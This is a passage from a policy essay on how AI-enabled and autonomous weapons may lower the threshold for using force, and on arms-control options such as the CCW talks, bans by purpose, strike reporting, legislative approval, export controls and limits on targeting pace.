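It is unclear whether separate rules for limited force would lead to more of it, because no such rules exist in law. The boat strikes suggest how a government might exploit a middle category. The Trump administration claimed the wartime right to kill the crews but denied that there were "hostilities" for Congress to vote on. But governments already use limited force without separate rules, and rules that made them give public reasons and set an end date would be stricter than current practice.

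Wood (2022) proposes sending autonomous weapons to the victim of an invasion as another kind of force short of war. NATO governments armed Ukraine but kept their troops out for fear of war with Russia, and Wood thinks autonomous weapons would let them help more at a similar risk. The victim could also place the weapons 20 kilometres inside its border and announce what they will attack, as an army marks a minefield. This is a good argument for helping Ukraine, but sponsors of unjust wars can use the same method, as the Emirates have reportedly done by supplying drones to the paramilitaries in Sudan.

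### What each argument depends on

| Argument | Who decides | Whether the cause is just | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap force makes rescues possible | Governments must be willing to help strangers | Some of the added wars must stop mass killing | Rescues must save more people than the other added wars kill |
| Cheap force leads to more war | Leaders must care about their own side's losses | Most of the added wars must be unjustified | The argument is strongest if only the weapon's owner is safer |
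| Drones reduce terrorism | Officials must identify targets correctly | The targets must be planning attacks on civilians | Attacks must fall overall, and not just move elsewhere |
| Robot armies bring fewer wars | Strong states must choose not to conquer weak ones | The weaker side must have little reason to resist | Occupation must do less harm than fighting |
| Robots should not kill | Operators must rarely permit lethal force | The people seized must be fighters or real suspects | The robots' targets must usually survive |
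| Limited force needs its own rules | Someone must be able to hold the government to them | The force must answer a serious wrong | People nearby must not live under permanent threat |

Engineers can make a weapon more accurate or less deadly and so influence who it harms, but they have little control over who will use it or for what cause. AI advice could improve a leader's forecasts without making the cause just.

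## How should arms control respond?

Most weapons treaties limit how a weapon harms people, and hardly any limit how often governments use force. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has protocols on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, on mines and booby traps, and on incendiary weapons such as napalm. The UN Charter restricts when a government may go to war, but its rules are the same for infantry and drones. A treaty could therefore make every AI-enabled weapon comply with the law of armed conflict without addressing a falling threshold for using force.

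The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited a technology because it protected its owner too well. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build very few defences against each other's nuclear missiles, since a well-defended country might be readier to strike first. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Each side could check the other's compliance by satellite, because interceptor sites and their radars are hard to hide. Satellite checks would not work for autonomous weapons, because a drone that waits for its operator's command can look the same as one whose software picks its own targets.

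### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. Its 128 members include all the leading military powers and decide by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement, without settling whether it would be binding. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

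At a meeting the following week, the group's chair said the report defines lethal autonomous weapon systems, confirms that the law of armed conflict applies to them, requires human judgement and control, and sets out measures on risk and accountability (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Nothing the chair listed concerns how often governments use force.

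The experts also left out rules that some governments wanted. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July draft, which barred armies from using autonomous weapons where they could not anticipate and limit the effects. But the draft no longer included an earlier rule that limited these weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Austria complained in September that a few delegations had then demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

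The main governments told that September meeting what they wanted next.

| Government | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Present law is enough, and each state should choose its own form of human control |
| United States | More expert work on how present law applies, and voluntary exchanges about national practice |
| India | More discussion, without stigmatising new technology |
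| China | Gradual development of rules, under a mandate that everyone accepts |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate that keeps the consensus |
| France | Willing to negotiate an agreement, but flexible about the mandate |
| Switzerland | A binding agreement, possibly with non-binding parts |
| Austria | Negotiations on a binding protocol, starting at once |

Support for negotiations grew over the autumn. In October, a group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing a Guardian report. Midway through the CCW's review conference in November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous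 weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort.

The proposal for a protocol on AI weapons failed in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a closed meeting in which the proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, delegates were still considering a text that would have had them "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold works for Lex International, which funds work towards a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but other reports confirm the result. The experts will meet in 2027 and 2028, and governments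 will then decide whether the text should be binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome of the UN talks on AI weapons a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it might fall short, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In September, Panama had questioned whether more discussion was worth the expense and suggested at most five days of meetings if the experts were only going to repeat themselves.

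The UN General Assembly, unlike the CCW, decides by vote. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and 166 states voted for another a year later. The United States supported both, then joined Russia in voting against the 2025 resolution. In 2026, 163 states supported the annual resolution (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). These resolutions are not binding, but they show that the lack of a treaty is not due to a lack of supporters.

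### What the word "lethal" leaves out

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a December 2025 draft by government experts, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other components that together can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention. According to a United Nations transcript of the September session, the chair explained that such a system is no less autonomous when a commander tells it to attack any tank it finds. The draft adds that a lethal system still meets this definition if people can use it in ways that only injure.

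That definition covers a robot with a rifle that aims at legs, but it is unclear whether it covers a turret that can fire only tear gas and sponge rounds. A government could argue that such a turret was never lethal. Critics could reply that the definition does not mention death, and that sponge rounds can kill anyway.

The CCW's narrow scope is a larger gap. The treaty applies only in armed conflict, and a 2001 amendment that extended it to civil wars excluded riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence". A police force could use fully autonomous tear gas drones against a protest without breaching a CCW protocol, even one whose definition covered every kind of weapon.

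Another reason many of the systems in this debate would fall outside the definition is that people choose or approve their targets. A soldier picks each target for the Israeli turrets in Hebron and Al-Aroub, and officers approve the targets that Maven and Lavender suggest. The draft covers machines that attack on their own, but the best evidence that AI speeds up killing is about software that advises people.

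Dropping "lethal" from the definition would still stop armies from escaping the rules by arming autonomous weapons with something less lethal than bullets. It would also make compliance easier to judge, since investigators would not have to decide whether a weapon was meant to kill. The main obstacle is that the definition is one of the few things all 128 governments have agreed on. The US delegate said in September that agreement on it had "long eluded" them, and few delegations will want to reopen it.

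### The ban on blinding lasers

The CCW has already banned a weapon that does not kill. Its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits using laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, and forbids members to transfer them to anyone. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue in 1986, and the ICRC later brought together eye specialists and military experts to study it. The United States cancelled a rifle-mounted laser in the autumn of 1995, and no army is known to have used such weapons on any scale since.

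Supporters of blinding lasers argued that it is better to be blind than dead, which is the simplest form of the substitution argument. But most wounded soldiers survive, and an army with lasers would keep its rifles. Suppose rifle fire hits 20 soldiers, killing five, and most of the others recover. If lasers had replaced the rifles and hit the same 20, five more people would be alive, but all 20 would be blind. If the army used both, five people would be dead and perhaps 20 would be blind.

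Governments agreed that deliberately and permanently blinding someone was unacceptable, whatever it replaced, so they did not have to settle how often each would happen. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban on this ground because they injure people with ordinary bullets and explosives. Opponents object to how these weapons select their victims, which cannot be determined from the injuries.

The protocol is also narrow. It has no inspectors, does not forbid production, and exempts incidental blindness from lawful uses of lasers, such as range-finding. Lasers that dazzle people only briefly remain legal. American soldiers in Iraq later used them at checkpoints to stop drivers they might otherwise have shot at, but also accidentally injured the eyes of some of their own comrades. Negotiators agreed quickly partly because few armies wanted a laser designed only to blind, whereas many want autonomous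 drones. Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can finish an attack without a pilot.

### Banning by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention instead bans chemicals according to the holder's purpose, so it also covers those invented after governments signed it. This approach would suit software better in some ways. A treaty on AI weapons could similarly forbid any system intended to select and attack people without human action, whatever its sensors or ammunition, with exceptions for uses such as defending a ship against incoming missiles.

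The weakness of this approach is that intent is hard to prove. Inspectors who find tonnes of nerve agent can ask what it is for, but a company can copy targeting software in seconds, and a program that recognises tanks may need only new training data to recognise people. In September, France and the United States both listed the review of modified systems among the questions the experts had not settled.

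Exemptions also need careful wording. The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts law enforcement without defining it, which caused years of argument that its members only partly settled in 2021. A treaty on autonomous weapons that exempted policing without defining it would probably cause the same argument.

Members of the chemical treaty could settle the matter by vote. If all 98 states on Stop Killer Robots' list belong to the CCW, they make up 77 percent of its members, more than the two-thirds majority that the chemical decision needed. But the CCW's consensus rule lets one government block them from opening negotiations.

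Treaty supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as Løvold thinks they now must. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international weapons sales. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Canada and its allies had similarly gone outside the CCW to negotiate the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, after CCW talks produced weaker rules.

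These treaties have influenced some governments that refused to join. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave it because they feared a Russian invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers would face the same pressure. India, South Africa and South Korea warned in September against moving the talks to rival forums. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate, so its warning is not just a defense of the veto.

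### A ban on targeting people

The ICRC wants the agreement to forbid autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording follows the mine ban's definition of an anti-personnel mine, and the reasoning is similar. A mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer, and the ICRC doubts that software could reliably recognise a fighter who is wounded or trying to surrender. It also expects such weapons to spread to policing.

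The ban would affect the threshold by preventing an army from releasing hundreds of drones to hunt individual fighters, the use in which autonomy would do most to remove the limit that human attention sets on killing. But it would not affect strikes in which an operator chooses each person, which include nearly all the drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. A government could still kill more people this way by using more operators.

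Outsiders would find the ban hard to verify before a war. Investigators can dig up a mine, but a drone that hunts vehicles may differ from one that hunts people only in a computer file. After an attack, investigators could examine the wreckage, much as the OPCW examined a gas grenade in Ukraine, and demand the weapon's records. That would catch repeated use better than a single violation.

If governments dropped "lethal" from the definition and adopted the ICRC's wording, the ban would also cover the robots that the philosopher Wood hopes would disarm soldiers without killing them. That would be a loss if such robots ever work well, but it may be acceptable given how easily a police state could overuse them. Governments that want these robots could instead ask for an exemption after testing them.

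### Police and borders

Rules on policing would have to come from outside the CCW. A new treaty could apply "under any circumstances", as the chemical and mine treaties do, so that a government could not avoid it by calling an operation law enforcement. This matters at borders, where the same turret might be used against both migrants and an invading army.

Such a treaty would be easier to check than one that applied only in war. Police work mostly at home, where courts, journalists and injured people can expose what they do. But many governments regard policing as their own business. Russia made this argument about incapacitating chemicals. States that accept limits on their armies may not want international limits on what their police can use.

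UN Human Rights' 2019 guidance on less-lethal weapons already covers many of these issues. It calls for legal reviews and independent testing before police adopt a weapon, and for the limits on use described earlier. The guidance is not binding, so its effect depends on whether governments write it into national law and enforce it.

Retraining in Chicago and a US court ruling both reduced Taser use, which is evidence that national rules can work. A government that wants less Taser use therefore does not have to wait for a treaty. It should still track shootings, since some evidence suggests that stricter Taser rules increase them.

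Police rules for turrets and drones would need to address the operator's distance from danger. An officer who faces no danger should have to wait longer before using force, and a supervisor should have to approve each use, as in the trial that Axon's ethics board designed. Police unions might object that this makes a safe tool slower to use than a pistol, which is a fair complaint when police face an armed attacker but a weak one when they face a protest.

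### Counting uses of force

Reporting strikes is easier for governments to accept because it does not forbid anything. It would also help researchers tell whether force has become more frequent, a recurring question in the evidence on drones that they cannot answer if armies hide their strikes.

Barack Obama ordered US intelligence officials in 2016 to publish yearly figures on strikes outside war zones and the deaths they caused. Donald Trump cancelled the requirement in 2019. An act of Congress would have been harder to cancel, and a requirement to report to an international body harder still. The UN Charter already requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council immediately, but governments that fight long drone campaigns do not report each strike.

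Besides a total, a useful report would include how sure the commander was of the target's identity, whether capture was possible, and what would have happened without the strike. Commanders could write self-serving answers, but a year of reports in which nobody ever considered capture would still be informative. Police reports could work the same way and include threats to use a weapon, as British Taser records already do.

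Outside groups such as Airwars and New America could compare official figures with press and local reports. They could detect a strike left out of the official figures much more easily if it hit a town than if it hit empty desert. Armed forces would object that publishing details reveals how they find targets. Delaying publication by six months or a year would partly address this.

The Geneva talks might also make progress on reporting, since some governments that resist a treaty have proposed similar measures. In September, the United States suggested that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law to autonomous weapons, and called this a confidence-building measure. India wants the experts' meetings to include similar exchanges. So far, these proposals cover rules and procedures. Adding the number of attacks would create little extra legal burden, although Russia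 is unlikely to tell Ukraine's allies how many autonomous drone attacks it launches.

### Asking a legislature first

If drones lower the threshold because leaders don't have to explain soldiers' deaths to the public, a vote in the legislature could restore some of the political risk. In August 2013 the British House of Commons refused to support an attack on Syria's government. Two years later, before Parliament had approved any British strikes in Syria, a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, near Raqqa. The prime minister, David Cameron, told Parliament more than two weeks later and called the strike an act of self-defence. It might have been justified, but it shows that a government can use a drone for a small attack without a vote.

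The National Security Powers Act, a 2021 US Senate bill that did not pass, would have defined remote attacks as "hostilities", so that presidents could no longer treat them as exempt from the War Powers Resolution.

Approval would probably do more to stop long campaigns than to stop single strikes, since leaders could still act first in an emergency. Compliance is easy to check when strikes are public. Secret strikes would bypass the vote and go unnoticed by the public, so this measure works only if strikes are reported.

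Presidents and prime ministers object that votes are slow and warn the enemy. A more serious objection is that legislators may not refuse. In October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to stop the strikes on suspected drug boats. A legislature controlled by the president's party may approve almost anything, though it then shares the blame. A one-year limit on each approval would make it decide again.

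### Export controls

Governments that cannot build armed drones have to buy them, so exporters can influence which governments' threshold for using force falls. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement that began in 1987, are expected to refuse most exports of drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which did more than any other drone to spread remote strikes, carries about 150 kilograms, so the regime's strictest rule does not cover it.

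The rule also shifted sales to other sellers. China, which is not a member, sold to some customers that the United States refused. In 2020, the United States began to relax its own reading of the rule. A control that only one major seller respects mostly changes which country makes the sale.

Controls based on the buyer's conduct would be more useful than limits on weight. A seller could require the buyer to report its strikes, allow inspectors to examine them, and lose spare parts and software updates if it attacked civilians. Large drones need constant maintenance, so the threat of losing support is credible. That threat has little effect on the use of cheap one-way drones, which a rebel group can assemble from commercial parts. If Turkey or China alone insisted on such terms, it would lose customers, and buyers would resent conditions that the sellers do not accept for themselves.

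The European Union's export rules are an existing model for controlling less-lethal weapons. The EU requires exporters to obtain a licence for portable electric-shock weapons and some irritant chemicals, and it can refuse one if police might use them for torture. Extending the licence to tear gas drones and remote-controlled turrets would need only a change to the list of controlled goods. The change would not affect Israel's use of the turrets, or any country that makes its own.

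### Slowing down

No treaty limits how fast an army may attack, although AI has changed targeting most by speeding it up. A government could set a minimum time for reviewing each target, or cap the number of targets one officer may approve in a shift. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states limit the duration, area and scale of autonomous weapons' use. No other major proposal comes closer to limiting the number of attacks.

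A minimum review time need not cripple a large army. The United States struck about 340 targets a day in the first 38 days of its war with Iran. If two people had each spent an hour checking every target, the work would have taken 680 hours a day, or 85 people working eight-hour shifts. That is more than Maven's 20-person cell, but far fewer than the 2,000 people used in 2003. An hour would give reviewers time to look for a school in an old photograph, though they might still miss it.

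Limits on the pace of targeting would need exceptions for missiles in flight and for targets that are about to move, such as a rocket launcher. Commanders under pressure might then describe every target as urgent. Targeting software could log how long each review took, and a military's own inspectors could read the logs. An enemy would never see them, so the limits will probably start as national policy or as rules among allies that share targeting systems. Armies also have a selfish reason to adopt limits, because missiles that hit the wrong building are wasted.

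### Is present law enough?

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm to civilians. The United States largely prefers to let each government impose its own controls. A Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in 2023, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and required senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before the military developed or fielded them.

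The argument for this position is partly humanitarian. A drone that can recognise a tank after losing its signal may hit the tank instead of crashing into a village. Automatic defences that shoot down rockets protect civilians, and no person could approve each shot in time. A ban that covered these systems would get people killed. A treaty could also bind only the governments that obey treaties, and leave them weaker than those that do not.

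These are good reasons to write a ban narrowly. The ICRC's proposal would still allow autonomous attacks on tanks, missiles and radars, so it would preserve most of the gains that defenders describe. Its opponents would have to show that machines can spare civilians when their targets are people, and there is little public evidence that they can.

Existing law addresses some of this concern by prohibiting attacks on civilians, arrests that use needless force and most wars of choice. But each government interprets the law for itself and can change its internal rules quickly. Two American presidents loosened or replaced their predecessors' standards for drone strikes without seeking outside approval. The same could happen to a national policy on autonomous weapons.

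The law of armed conflict does not limit the number of attacks, so people who consider it sufficient overlook the threshold problem. Supporters of a treaty tend to overlook it too. A complete ban on autonomous weapons would leave Reapers, Tasers and remote-controlled turrets as easy to use as they are today. Reporting requirements, legislative approval and police rules would do more to raise the threshold for using them, and most of these measures require only a national law.
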